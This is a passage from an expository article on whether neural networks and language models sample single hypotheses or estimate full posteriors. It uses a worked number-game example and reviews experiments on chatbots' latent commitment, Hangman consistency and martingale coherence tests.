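# Whether neural networks sample hypotheses or estimate posteriors, and how to test which

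## Two ways to infer a hidden concept

Neural networks, like people, often have to infer something that their input doesn't state, such as the rule behind a series of numbers, the topic of a document, or the illness behind a list of symptoms. Such a hidden rule, topic or cause is called a latent concept, and each value it might take is a hypothesis. The data usually fit several hypotheses. A system can consider all of them, weighting each by its probability, or it can pick one, with a chance roughly equal to its probability, and proceed as if it were true. Cognitive scientists and neuroscientists have debated since the 2000s which description fits people and brains, and the debate has since extended to language models, the neural networks that predict text piece by piece. The two kinds of system are hard to tell apart because they can give the same answers on average.

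### One number and three rules

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum had eight people play a game with a hidden set of whole numbers up to 100. A player sees one or more numbers drawn at random from the set, then rates how probable it is that other numbers belong to it. Tenenbaum's model uses 5,083 hypotheses, but for simplicity, suppose the player sees 16 and only three rules are possible: the powers of two from 2 upwards (6 numbers), the squares (10 numbers) and the even numbers (50 numbers).

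The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before any data arrive. Here it is one third for each rule. The likelihood is the probability of the data if a given hypothesis is true. Every member of the hidden set is equally likely to come up, so the chance of seeing 16 is 1/6 under powers of two, 1/10 under squares and 1/50 under even numbers. The posterior is the probability of each hypothesis once the data are in, and Bayes' rule gives it by multiplying prior and likelihood and dividing by the total. With x for the data and c for the latent concept:

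p(c|x) = p(x|c) p(c) / Σ p(x|c′) p(c′), with the sum running over all hypotheses c′

Because the priors are equal, they cancel, and each hypothesis's posterior probability is its likelihood divided by the sum of all three likelihoods, 0.287. This gives 0.581 for powers of two, 0.349 for squares and 0.070 for even numbers.

The player still has to say something about a new number. The posterior predictive is the probability of the next observation y, averaged over the hypotheses with their posterior weights:

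p(y|x) = Σ p(y|c) p(c|x), with the sum running over all hypotheses c

The number 32 is a power of two and even but not a square, so it belongs to the hidden set with probability 0.581 + 0.070 = 0.651. The number 36 is a square and even but not a power of two, so its probability is 0.419. The number 22 is even but neither a square nor a power of two, so its probability is 0.070.

More examples quickly separate the hypotheses. The numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64 together rule out the squares, and each one multiplies the odds of powers of two over even numbers by 50/6, or about 8.3, which brings the odds to roughly 4,800 to 1. Researchers often use the logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, because each example then adds the same amount, here 2.12, regardless of what came before it.

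Tenenbaum's players behaved much like this. After seeing only 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, with 8 rated a little higher than 9 or 6. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated nearly every number close to 1 if it was a power of two and close to 0 if it was not. A model that averaged over all hypotheses fitted the ratings with an R² of 0.91, compared with 0.47 for a model that always applied the most specific rule consistent with the examples. But the ratings were averaged over eight people, so they cannot show whether any single player had several rules in mind.

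### The same sum in language models

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that this too is inference over latent concepts. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey of the field, describes this as the first such proposal. Xie and colleagues give the example of a prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gives "Polish" the highest probability, although nobody explicitly trained it to learn from lists of examples.

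Their explanation starts from training. To continue a document well, a model has to infer what sort of document it is; a short biography, say, tends to run from name to nationality to occupation. The examples in a prompt share a concept of this sort, and the model infers it in the same way. For the mathematics, Xie and colleagues let each training document come from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unseen states and emits a token from each, with the latent concept fixing how it moves. They then proved that, as examples accumulate, the likelihood of every rival concept shrinks exponentially relative to the true one. The condition is that each example must separate the concepts by more than the prompt's odd format blurs them. (The jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" is rare in real biographies.)

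They describe the model as "selecting" the concept, which can be misleading. They mean that one term comes to dominate a weighted sum, without any sampling. Their theory also assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly, so that its output is the posterior predictive. A network could meet that assumption through many different internal mechanisms.

One of those ways involves no hypotheses. *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (Mittal, Bracher and colleagues, 2025) separates networks that map a dataset directly to a prediction from networks that map it to a posterior over parameters, and places ordinary in-context learning in the first group. A network in that group could output 0.651 for the number 32 without representing the posterior probabilities 0.581, 0.349 and 0.070 anywhere in its activations. So a network can predict correctly without estimating a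 posterior.

### What each system does on one run

On a single run, a posterior estimator's internal state holds graded weights over the hypotheses, and the system uses those weights. A sampler's internal state holds one hypothesis or a few, each drawn with roughly its posterior probability. A best-guess system always acts on the most probable hypothesis. If all three have seen the number 16 and report a probability for each new number, they behave as follows.

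| System | Internal state on one run | 32, one run | 32, average | 36, one run | 36, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior estimator | All three rules, weighted 0.581, 0.349, 0.070 | 0.651 | 0.651 | 0.419 | 0.419 |
| One-sample sampler | One rule, a different one on different runs | 0 or 1 | 0.651 | 0 or 1 | 0.419 |
| Best-guess system | Powers of two, every time | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The averages distinguish the best-guess system from the other two, but they don't distinguish the sampler from the estimator. A single run would easily separate those two if the experimenter could see a probability, but often the only output is a yes or a no. An estimator that says yes to 32 with probability 0.651 is then indistinguishable, on this question, from a one-sample sampler. An estimator that says yes whenever the probability exceeds one half gives the same answers as the best-guess system,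 accepting 32 and rejecting 36 every time.

That second confusion is sometimes avoidable. Suppose the even numbers start with five times the prior of either rival. The posteriors after 16 become 0.455 for powers of two and 0.273 for each of the others. Powers of two is still the best guess, so a best-guess system rejects 36. Squares and even numbers now hold 0.545 between them, so the estimator accepts it. (Joint answers to two questions from the same run can do more than single answers.)

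In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) gave the number game to o1-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model. For each of 255 sets of examples, they asked for a yes or no on every number from 1 to 100 and averaged the answers over ten trials. They measured how far these averages were from the predictions of several Bayesian models, on a scale where 0 means identical. Human answers, which were also averages of yes and no, were closest to the models that average over hypotheses. Their distance was 0.30 from the best-fitting version and 0.66 from a model that picks whichever hypothesis makes the examples most probable. The answers from o1-mini were closer to picking (0.42) than to averaging (0.49).

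The reversal comes largely from trials with one example, where o1-mini rarely accepted anything but the number it had just seen. A pure likelihood-maximiser does the same, because the hypotheses include intervals holding a single number, and no hypothesis makes 16 more probable than the set {16} does. o1-mini could therefore be a best-guess system, but it could equally be an estimator with a strict threshold for saying yes. The model is also now two years old. The human averages look like posterior estimates but could also come from sampling. At least nine people answered each question, and if each followed a single sampled rule, their average would be much the same.

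Researchers have also used the speed at which answers change as evidence. In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) contrast model averaging, which a posterior estimator does, with model selection, which uses only the most probable hypothesis. They gave GPT-3.5 repeating patterns of heads and tails, and its output switched from random-looking flips to exact repetition once the context was long enough. They took the sharpness of the switch as a sign of model selection.

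A graded posterior can also produce a steep, S-shaped learning curve. If a player starts at 1,000 to 1 against powers of two and in favour of even numbers, then sees examples that fit both, exact averaging gives powers of two a probability of 6% after two examples, 37% after three and 83% after four. A sudden switch is therefore weak evidence for selection unless one also knows how fast the evidence accumulated.

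### How many samples make a posterior

A sampler can draw several rules independently and estimate the probability p that a number fits the concept. The estimate is the fraction of sampled rules that the number satisfies, and with k samples its standard error is √(p(1−p)/k). For the number 32, where p is 0.651, the standard error is about 0.48 with one sample, 0.15 with ten and 0.05 with a hundred. A system with a hundred samples would report a value close to 0.651 on every run, so for most purposes it is a posterior estimator.

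The difference is therefore one of degree, and people disagree about where it starts to matter. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) quote an objection from Mozer, Pashler and Homaei, who would have accepted a model needing 20 samples per person as another form of the Bayesian account but considered a model needing only two qualitatively different. Statisticians tend to want more than 20. According to a standard textbook that Vul and colleagues cite, 100 samples are often enough, but 2,500 or more are sometimes needed because small sets miss rare events. In the number game, for example, ten samples leave out the concept "even numbers" 48% of the time, and the system then gives 22 a probability of exactly zero.

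### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. At each token position, a layer computes an update from the vectors at that position and earlier ones, and adds it to the vector already there. This running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. One run from input tokens to these probabilities is called a forward pass.

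A separate step then picks a token. The temperature, T, controls how random this choice is. The software divides every score by T before turning the scores into probabilities. T = 1 leaves the network's probabilities unchanged, and as T approaches 0, the probability of picking the most probable token approaches 1. Suppose yes and no are the only possible answers and the network gives yes a probability of 0.651. At T = 0.5, that probability rises to 0.777. So even a perfect posterior estimator answers in proportion to the posterior only at T = 1.

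Researchers have three main tools for looking at what happens before that step.

- A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read some quantity from a network's activations (the numbers it computes along the way). In the number game one could try to read the weight on "squares" from the residual stream on a single run, and see whether it comes out near 0.35 or near 0 or 1.
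- Steering means adding a chosen vector to the activations to change behaviour. If v is the residual stream at some layer and d is a direction that goes with "powers of two", steering replaces v by v + m·d, where m sets the strength. If the network uses that direction as its belief, its answers about 32 and 36 should move in opposite directions.
- Patching means replacing activations in one run with activations from another. One could take the residual stream from a run with 16, 8, 2 and 64 and put it into a run with 16 alone. If that vector carries the belief, the probability for 36 should drop from 0.419 to almost nothing.

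A probe alone can find a quantity that the network computes but never uses. A posterior estimator must, by definition, use the quantity it computes, so steering and patching matter more here than probing.

### Where chance can enter

Given the same weights and tokens, a standard transformer computes the same probabilities every time, apart from small rounding differences in the hardware. A model that outputs yes for 32 in 65% of repeated runs at temperature 1 has therefore computed the same probability, 0.65, in every run. A network that samples hypotheses needs randomness, or a substitute for it, which could enter in five places.

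1. The choice of an output token is random at any temperature above zero. When the answer is a single token, this randomness comes after all the inference is over.
2. A model may write its hypothesis out before answering. Bigelow and colleagues noted in their 2023 paper that each generated token joins the context for the next one. Once the words "the rule is powers of two" are on the page, every later forward pass takes them as input. The model and its token-picker together can then act as a sampler, even if each forward pass on its own holds a graded posterior.
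3. The network's choice of hypothesis may depend on irrelevant wording. One phrasing of the question could tip it towards squares and another towards powers of two, with the right frequencies across many phrasings, although each prompt taken alone gives a fixed result.
4. Somebody can add noise to the activations, or leave on dropout, a training technique that switches off random units. Brains are noisy without any help.
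5. Training runs differ in their random starting weights and in the order of their data. Each trained network might fix on one rule for good, so that a large collection of networks samples from the posterior while every member is a best-guess system.

The third possibility is the hardest to establish. Language models do react to details that should not matter. The 2023 paper cites evidence that seemingly equivalent prompts can produce very different behaviour, and the small networks that Xie and colleagues trained on synthetic data were sensitive to the order of the examples. Mittal and colleagues point out that the true posterior ignores order when examples are independent. But sensitivity to such details counts as sampling only if the resulting hypotheses appear with frequencies close to their posterior probabilities. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab also argue in a blog post on in-context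 learning that a prompt's format can itself be evidence about the concept, which would make some wording relevant.

There is also reason to doubt that training would produce such a hidden draw. Pretraining penalises a network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A graded prediction of 0.651 for the number 32 has an average penalty of 0.65. A network that used the wording to pick one rule, then put 0.9 on the answer that rule implied, would have an average penalty of 1.10. This favours graded predictions within a single forward pass, but it does not require the network to produce them from graded weights over hypotheses. Later rounds of training, which often reward whole answers, may not apply the same pressure.

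### An open question about the algorithm

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, use the same sum over concepts to predict how examples and steering jointly shift a language model's answers. They leave open how the model carries out the inference, and ask whether it resembles Monte Carlo methods or variational inference. Monte Carlo methods represent a distribution by random draws from it. Variational inference uses deterministic optimisation to find the member of a simpler family of distributions that is closest to the true one.

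Sanborn (2015), in *Types of approximation for probabilistic cognition*, notes that sampling becomes exact with enough draws but has no general guarantee of accuracy with only a few, whereas variational methods can be very fast but stay biased however long they run. He suggests that sampling more easily explains variability in behaviour, while variational methods more easily explain consistent errors.

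Monte Carlo corresponds only loosely to the sampler, and variational inference only loosely to the posterior estimator. A variational method restricted to distributions that put all their weight on one hypothesis produces a single best guess. After the example 16, the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of distance that such a method minimizes, is 0.54 for powers of two, 1.05 for squares and 2.66 for even numbers, so the method picks powers of two every time. With only three rules to consider, a network could also compute the posterior exactly, without either kind of approximation.

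A good Bayesian fit does not settle whether a network samples hypotheses or estimates a posterior. Bigelow and colleagues fitted their 2026 model to averages over a language model's behaviour because it fits the averages better than the raw data. They compare this to findings that people's answers can look optimal in aggregate even when their individual answers do not.

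## The hidden-number game and the limits of answers alone

In the number game the player has to find a hidden rule, whereas in twenty questions the player who answers claims to hold the secret, and nobody else can check. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) uses twenty questions in a thought experiment about chatbots. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, asks it some yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the person then regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well.

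A human player who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one both times. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the chatbot never chose an object. It makes each answer fit the earlier ones and names an object only when asked. They describe the objects that still fit as being in "superposition", meaning a probability distribution over ways the text could continue. They take no position on whether the network represents those objects internally, so they are describing its behaviour and not claiming that it estimates a posterior. They give no trial counts. A footnote says that a chatbot could easily avoid the problem by recording an object in a hidden monologue.

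Commitment means settling on one hypothesis before any output reveals it. The regenerate button is a useful test for commitment because it returns the network to an earlier point. A transformer computes the same probabilities from the same text, so if it had settled on an object while reading that text, it would have the same object at the second attempt.

### Ten probabilities that should add up to one

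In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran the thought experiment on 17 language models. They asked each model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 and keep it secret. After an acknowledgement that the model had thought of one, they asked a single question, such as whether the number was 7. They ran 200 separate trials for each of the ten numbers, at a temperature of 1.

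Suppose a model really does pick a number x before the question arrives, and answers truthfully. It then says yes to i exactly when x = i, so its probability of saying yes to i equals its probability of having picked i. Added up over all ten questions, these probabilities must come to 1, however strongly the model favours some numbers:

Σ P(yes to i) = Σ P(x = i) = 1, with both sums running over i from 1 to 10

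Eleven of the 17 models scored below 0.05, which means they said no to almost everything. (One of them, o1-mini, is listed at −0.005, which is presumably a misprint because a sum of frequencies can't be negative.) The other six were OpenAI's o3-mini at 0.205, Meta's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1 at 0.465, DeepSeek-R1 at 0.640, the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1 at 0.980, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o at 1.085, and the 405-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1 at 1.195. Neither size nor recency explains this order. The May and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o both scored 0.

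The score of 1.085 also depended on the range of numbers. When Huang and colleagues had the same model choose from 1 to 3, it scored 2.18, so on average it answered yes to more than two of the three possible numbers. It scored 2.025 with nine numbers and 0.08 with twenty. They conclude that the models do not hold a number. On their account, a model estimates how likely a guess is to be right, and answers no because any one guess out of ten is probably wrong.

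### What the score can and cannot refute

A system can score 1 without storing a number. If it answers yes at random to each of n numbers with probability 1/n, the probabilities add up to 1. A posterior estimator that answers yes to each number with the probability it assigns to that number also scores 1, because probabilities over a full set of alternatives add up to 1. The 8-billion-parameter LLaMA's score of 0.980 is therefore not evidence that it had stored a number.

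A score far from 1 refutes only the claim that a system both committed to a number and answered honestly, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. A system that had settled on 7 but said no to every question would score 0. So would an estimator that says yes only when a number's probability exceeds one half, if no number is that probable. The eleven models that scored near zero could be such estimators, or they could just tend to say no.

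The individual answers are more informative than their sum. If every trial has exactly the same text up to the question, the network reaches the question in the same internal state each time. Any number it had settled on by then would also be the same, so it should answer yes to "is it 7?" in nearly all trials or nearly none. But GPT-4o (August 2024) said yes to 7 in 60.5% of trials, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%. This suggests that the model had not settled on a number and that random token sampling determined each answer.

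This argument depends on the text being identical in every trial. Huang and colleagues quote the acknowledgement as a single sentence, which suggests that they inserted it into every trial, but they don't say so. One of their results gives some reason to doubt it. In one variant they set top-p, which limits the choice of token to the most probable ones, to 0.1. When the only options are yes and no, that setting always selects the more probable one, so identical text should give yes to 7 in either 0% or 100% of trials. They report 82%, so something else must have differed between trials, perhaps the wording of the acknowledgement or rounding on OpenAI's servers.

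If that unknown difference had determined the number, the random choice of token would not have affected the answer, and the share of yes answers should have been about the same at both settings. It was 82% at one and 60.5% at the other, a gap too large for chance to explain in 200 trials. The 60.5% therefore still counts against commitment, unless the model wrote its own acknowledgements and the settings changed those too. A rerun with inserted text and recorded token probabilities would easily settle the question.

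The reasoning models that Huang and colleagues tested, such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, write hidden reasoning before they answer, and they could pick a number there. If Huang and colleagues did insert the acknowledgement, these models also had no turn of their own in which to do so.

### Contradictions over a long game

Huang and colleagues also ran a version of twenty questions with up to 250 questions per game. A model had to think of an object and then answer questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant or shorter than a guitar. The questions covered volume, length, weight, density and hardness, and used 60 reference objects whose order on each scale was fixed in advance. A game ended when no object could fit all the answers so far, for example if the model had said its object was both heavier than an elephant and lighter than a cat.

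The test covered only two models, both from 2024, with 200 games each. GPT-4o lasted 74.55 questions on average before contradicting itself and finished 13.5% of its games without a contradiction. GPT-4o mini lasted 41.43 questions on average and contradicted itself in every game.

Huang and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to the lack of a stored object, but their control conditions make that hard to accept. When they told GPT-4o the object at every step, so that it had nothing to remember, it still contradicted itself in 79% of games. When they also supplied the correct rankings, it did so in 72.5%. Most of the contradictions must come from something else, such as poor comparisons or the difficulty of staying accurate over 250 questions.

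More fundamentally, consistent answers in the game don't show that a system has committed to an object. A system with no object in mind would also never contradict itself if it checked each new answer against all its earlier ones. Huang and colleagues make this point about GPT-4o's successful games, which they attribute to better checking.

The third experiment is based on a magic trick. The model thinks of four numbers, repeats them to make eight, then shuffles, sets aside and discards numbers as instructed. The last number left always equals the one set aside. The largest LLaMA did best among the models that answered without written reasoning, giving matching numbers in 26% of trials. DeepSeek-R1, which could write out the whole sequence in its hidden reasoning, gave matching numbers in all 150 trials. A model could fail because it had no numbers to begin with, or because it could not carry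 out the manipulations without writing them down.

### Newer models and their private notes

The newest models in the study by Huang and colleagues date from April 2025. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer ones, and whether keeping the hidden reasoning makes a difference. It used OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen3, in two sizes each. The model played the host in Hangman or a patient with a secret illness.

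After four turns, Baldelli and colleagues copied the conversation several times. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its secret. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was one of five candidate words or illnesses, which all fitted the conversation so far and included the revealed secret. To pass, a model had to confirm the revealed secret and reject the other four candidates. Each condition had 50 games.

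| Task | Passed, hidden reasoning discarded after each turn | Passed, hidden reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Hangman | 2–12% | 82–98% |
| Secret illness | 2–26% | 16–82% |

The ranges cover the four models. Short private notes, updated after every turn, worked about as well as keeping all the reasoning. They raised the larger GPT-OSS model's pass rate to 98% in Hangman and 96% in the secret-illness task.

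Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a chatbot whose replies depend only on the public conversation cannot stay consistent with a secret while leaving other secrets possible. The proof assumes that the same public text could conceal either of two secrets, and shows that one set of reply probabilities cannot fit both. But a model could settle on "planet" every time it saw the opening message. It would need no private memory, because the same text would lead it back to the same word on each turn, and many other words would still fit what the public had seen. Such a model could not choose different secrets after identical text, but it would still be a counterexample to the broader claim. It is also plausible, since "planet" was the larger GPT-OSS model's most common choice.

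They also tried three commercial chatbots in November 2025, running GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three played the game and then, when challenged, replied that they had no stored word. The summary of Gemini 3's hidden reasoning shows that it drew one definite word on each turn, but not the same word. It chose "GALAXY" on the first turn, then reasoned from "JUNGLE" when the user asked about the letter A, and answered that there was none. These are single conversations, and all three companies have since released newer models.

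Whether a chatbot can still read its earlier hidden reasoning now depends on the model and the settings. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* documentation page, which covers GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, describes a conversation in which the software discards reasoning between steps. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI offers "persisted reasoning", which lets the model reuse earlier reasoning on later turns, and it lists the same feature for GPT-6. Anthropic's "preserved thinking" check on Claude Fable 5.1 rejects requests from new accounts if they edit the earlier conversation.

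A 2026 chatbot that claims to have thought of a number may therefore have written one down in text it can still read. It would then be truly committed to that number, but this would reveal little about what the network does within a single forward pass.

### Why a sampler and an estimator can give the same answers

A model with no private notes could answer every question coherently without having sampled one hypothesis and stuck to it, as the number game with three rules shows.

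After the example 16, the posterior is 0.581 for powers of two, 0.349 for squares and 0.070 for even numbers. The experimenter asks whether 32 and then 36 belong to the set. A one-sample sampler draws one rule and uses it for both questions. Only the even-numbers rule includes both 32 and 36, so the sampler answers yes to both with probability 0.070. A system that answered each question separately, ignoring its other answer, would answer yes to both with probability 0.651 × 0.419 = 0.273. A posterior estimator doesn't have to behave this way, even though it never picks a rule.

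But a language model's first answer becomes part of its input for the second. Suppose the estimator answers yes to 32 and treats that answer as a fact about the set. That rules out squares and raises the probabilities to 0.581/0.651 = 0.893 for powers of two and 0.070/0.651 = 0.107 for even numbers. The estimator therefore answers yes to 36 with probability 0.107, and yes to both with probability 0.651 × 0.107 = 0.070. The sampler has the same probability of answering yes to both, and the two also match on the other combinations.

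| Answers to 32 and 36 | One-sample sampler | Estimator that updates on its first answer | Separate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 0.070 | 0.651 × 0.107 = 0.070 | 0.273 |
| Yes, no | 0.581 | 0.651 × 0.893 = 0.581 | 0.379 |
| No, yes | 0.349 | 0.349 × 1 = 0.349 | 0.146 |
| No, no | 0 | 0.349 × 0 = 0 | 0.203 |

The same holds for any number of questions. Write a₁, …, a_k for the answers and x for the original data. Then

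Π p(aᵢ | x, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁) = Σ p(c|x) Π p(aᵢ|c), with the sum running over all hypotheses c

The left side describes the estimator, which updates after each of its own answers, and the right side describes the sampler, which draws c once and keeps it. Both sides equal the joint probability of all the answers, so no list of questions in a single conversation can distinguish the two systems.

Three conditions have to hold: the systems share the same prior and likelihoods, the estimator answers in proportion to its probabilities, and it treats its own answers as data. An estimator that ignored its own answers would match the last column of the table. Joint answers can therefore expose a system that ignores its earlier answers, which single answers cannot do.

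Gemini 3's change of word suggests another system to compare. Before every answer, this hypothetical system would draw a fresh rule from the posterior given its earlier answers. It too would say yes to both 32 and 36 with probability 0.070. It would always hold one definite hypothesis, but it wouldn't be committed to keeping it for the next answer.

The equivalence no longer holds if the experimenter can copy the system partway through. The experimenter makes two copies of whatever the system has stored, then asks one about 32 and the other about 36. If a sampler drew its rule before the split, both copies have the same rule, and both answer yes in 7% of runs. An estimator's copies have no access to each other's answers, so both answer yes in 27.3% of runs. The regenerate button and the copied Hangman games rely on the same principle. Nobody can copy a person partway through a game, so researchers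 studying people have to ask the same person more than once.

A plain transformer reading identical text has no randomness before the split, so the copies are unnecessary. One can check whether its probability of saying yes to 32 is near 0 or 1, but a value of 0.651 would not show that it holds weights on the three rules.

### When predictions imply a posterior

The estimator in that argument used explicit hypotheses, but a predictor can behave in exactly the same way without any. Suppose a predictor's only rule is to give heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses of a coin. It gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss and 2/3 after one head, so its probability of two heads is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. A sampler that picks the coin's bias θ uniformly between 0 and 1 and uses it for every toss gives two heads a probability equal to the average of θ², which is also 1/3.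 The two assign the same probability to every other sequence too, although the predictor stores only h and n.

This works because the predictor's sequences are exchangeable, meaning that their probability does not depend on their order. Heads then tails has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and so does tails then heads. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, explain the general result, which is de Finetti's theorem. If a system's predictions define an exchangeable sequence of unlimited length, then, under mild conditions, one can always write the probability of the data as an average over a latent parameter:

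p(z₁, …, zₙ) = ∫ p(z₁|θ) ⋯ p(zₙ|θ) π(θ) dθ

Here π is a prior that the predictions imply. The system behaves as if it had a prior over θ and updated it by Bayes' rule, and also as if it had drawn one θ at the start and kept it. The formula is consistent with both descriptions, so it doesn't establish which, if either, is the actual mechanism.

The numbers 32 and 36 have different probabilities from the start, so the answers about them are not exchangeable in this sense. The argument there relies on coherence, meaning that the order of the questions must not matter. Asking about 36 first gives 0.419 × 0.167, which is again 0.070.

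### Testing for coherence

Falck and colleagues test a consequence of exchangeability called the martingale property. Given the same data, the prediction for the next observation must equal the prediction for any later one, averaged over what might happen in between:

p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) for every k ≥ 1

The coin predictor passes this test. It starts with a probability of 1/2 for heads. If it simulates one toss and updates on the result, it moves to 2/3 after a head and 1/3 after a tail. Each is equally likely, so its average stays at 1/2. A predictor that instead moved from 1/2 to 0.9 after a head and 0.4 after a tail would raise its average to 0.65 without any new information from outside. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination".

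They gave each language model a list of observations, had it generate many continuations, and compared early generated values with later ones. They checked whether the average drifted and whether the change from an earlier value to a later one was related to the value just before, and compared the results with those of a Bayesian reference model that generated continuations in the same way. They also measured how much the continuations varied, since that variation should shrink at a known rate as the observed data grow. The models were the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, GPT-3.5, two sizes of GPT-3, and, in some of the experiments, GPT-4.

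When the models were given 50 coin tosses and continued the sequence for 25 more, most stayed within the range expected from the Bayesian reference. GPT-4 was the main exception. Deviations became more frequent when the continuations were 100 tosses long. When the data were 100 numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly. In a task with patients' symptoms and diagnoses written as text, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated. The spread shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and was closer to the Bayesian rate in Mistral and the larger GPT-3.

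Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. This follows for exact Bayesian inference on exchangeable data, but the long continuations are weak evidence against approximate Bayesian inference, because small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it will go wrong in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step continuations. Falck and colleagues note this problem and preferred short continuations because of it.

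A model may also fail the test because it makes a reasonable assumption that the test excludes. A Bayesian who allows for someone swapping the coin partway through should predict later tosses differently from the next one, and would fail the martingale test while following Bayes' rule perfectly. Ordinary text often changes subject, so it is reasonable for a language model to allow for similar changes. Falck and colleagues suggest that later training on instructions made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less coherent, which is also plausible, but all these models are from 2023 or earlier, and the results can't be assumed to hold for current ones.

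The martingale test cannot distinguish a sampler from an estimator. A system that draws θ once and keeps it and a system that updates a full posterior both have the martingale property, so a clear failure counts against exact versions of both.

### Recovering a posterior from continuations

When a network's predictions are coherent, its continuations contain more information than its next prediction. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) uses a method called predictive Monte Carlo to recover, from these continuations, the posterior that a network's behaviour implies. The method needs only the network's ordinary output. A Bayes-filtered transformer is one trained on sequences generated by drawing a latent concept from a prior, then drawing data that depend on it.

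1. Give the network some data, such as a list of coin tosses.
2. Let it generate a long continuation, one token at a time, reading its own output as it goes.
3. Calculate the latent quantity from the whole sequence. For coin tosses, this is the share of heads.
4. Repeat many times. The collected values approximate the implied posterior. Starting from an empty list gives the implied prior instead.

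In the simplest example, the network had trained on coins with biases drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the data were 5 heads and 27 tails. The correct posterior has a mean of 6/34, or 0.176, and a standard deviation of about 0.064. The values recovered from the network followed this distribution closely. Its prediction for the next toss could not have shown this alone, because a system that put all its probability on a bias of exactly 0.176 would make the same prediction. The share of heads in that system's long continuations, however, would settle near 0.176 every time.

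Aswadi and colleagues then applied the method to three kinds of task: drawing coloured balls from urns, fitting lines to points, and predicting sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on only a few latent concepts behave as though no others exist, while networks trained on many behave as though they had learned the wider family. The recovered posteriors showed this shift in all three tasks, including the urn task, where comparing predictions at the chosen prompt length did not reveal it.

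Even a long continuation does not show whether the network represents one rule or a distribution over rules on a given run. Suppose a coherent predictor has seen 16 in the number game and must continue the list. By chance, its first few numbers will favour one of the rules. It then uses those numbers as evidence, so the rest of the list follows the same rule. About 58% of its long continuations would consist of powers of two, 35% of squares and 7% of even numbers. Each list would look as if the system had chosen a rule in advance, and a sampler that did choose one in advance would produce lists in the same proportions.

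The method also assumes that the network's own continuations are exchangeable, or have the corresponding property for sequences where each symbol depends on the last. Aswadi and colleagues could not verify this for a trained transformer. In the line-fitting task, a network trained on eight lines gave sensible results for data from those lines, but for data from other lines the recovered posterior matched neither of the two they had expected. They don't know whether the network's actual posterior was that odd or the method had failed. It is also unknown whether the method works on large language models.

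## Repeated guesses by people

Psychologists can't return a person to an earlier mental state or observe the probability behind a "yes", so they have had to infer the mind's algorithm from large collections of answers. Averages over many people often matched Bayesian models closely, but individuals differed from one another far more than the models seemed to allow. Psychologists proposed sampling as an explanation for this mismatch.

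In category-learning experiments, for example, participants study items from two categories, A and B, and then sort new ones. Goodman, Tenenbaum, Feldman and Griffiths (2008) built a model that weights every logical rule for telling the categories apart by its posterior probability. Vul and colleagues report that it predicted almost perfectly the share of people who would put each item in category A. Goodman's group then looked at the whole pattern of answers each person gave on seven test items, using data from more than 100 people. Averaging over all the rules predicted these patterns poorly, even with an allowance for random slips. The patterns fitted much better if each person was assumed to have adopted one rule or a few, with each rule adopted about as often as its posterior probability would suggest.

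Random slips can't explain this result, because they make a person's seven answers less consistent with one another, and the answers were more consistent than the averaging model predicted. The result also counts against an estimator that works out each answer separately, but not against one that treats its own earlier answers as data, because that estimator gives the same joint distribution of answers as a sampler. People can usually remember how they sorted the previous item, so they may be using their earlier answers in this way.

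### Does one person know the whole distribution?

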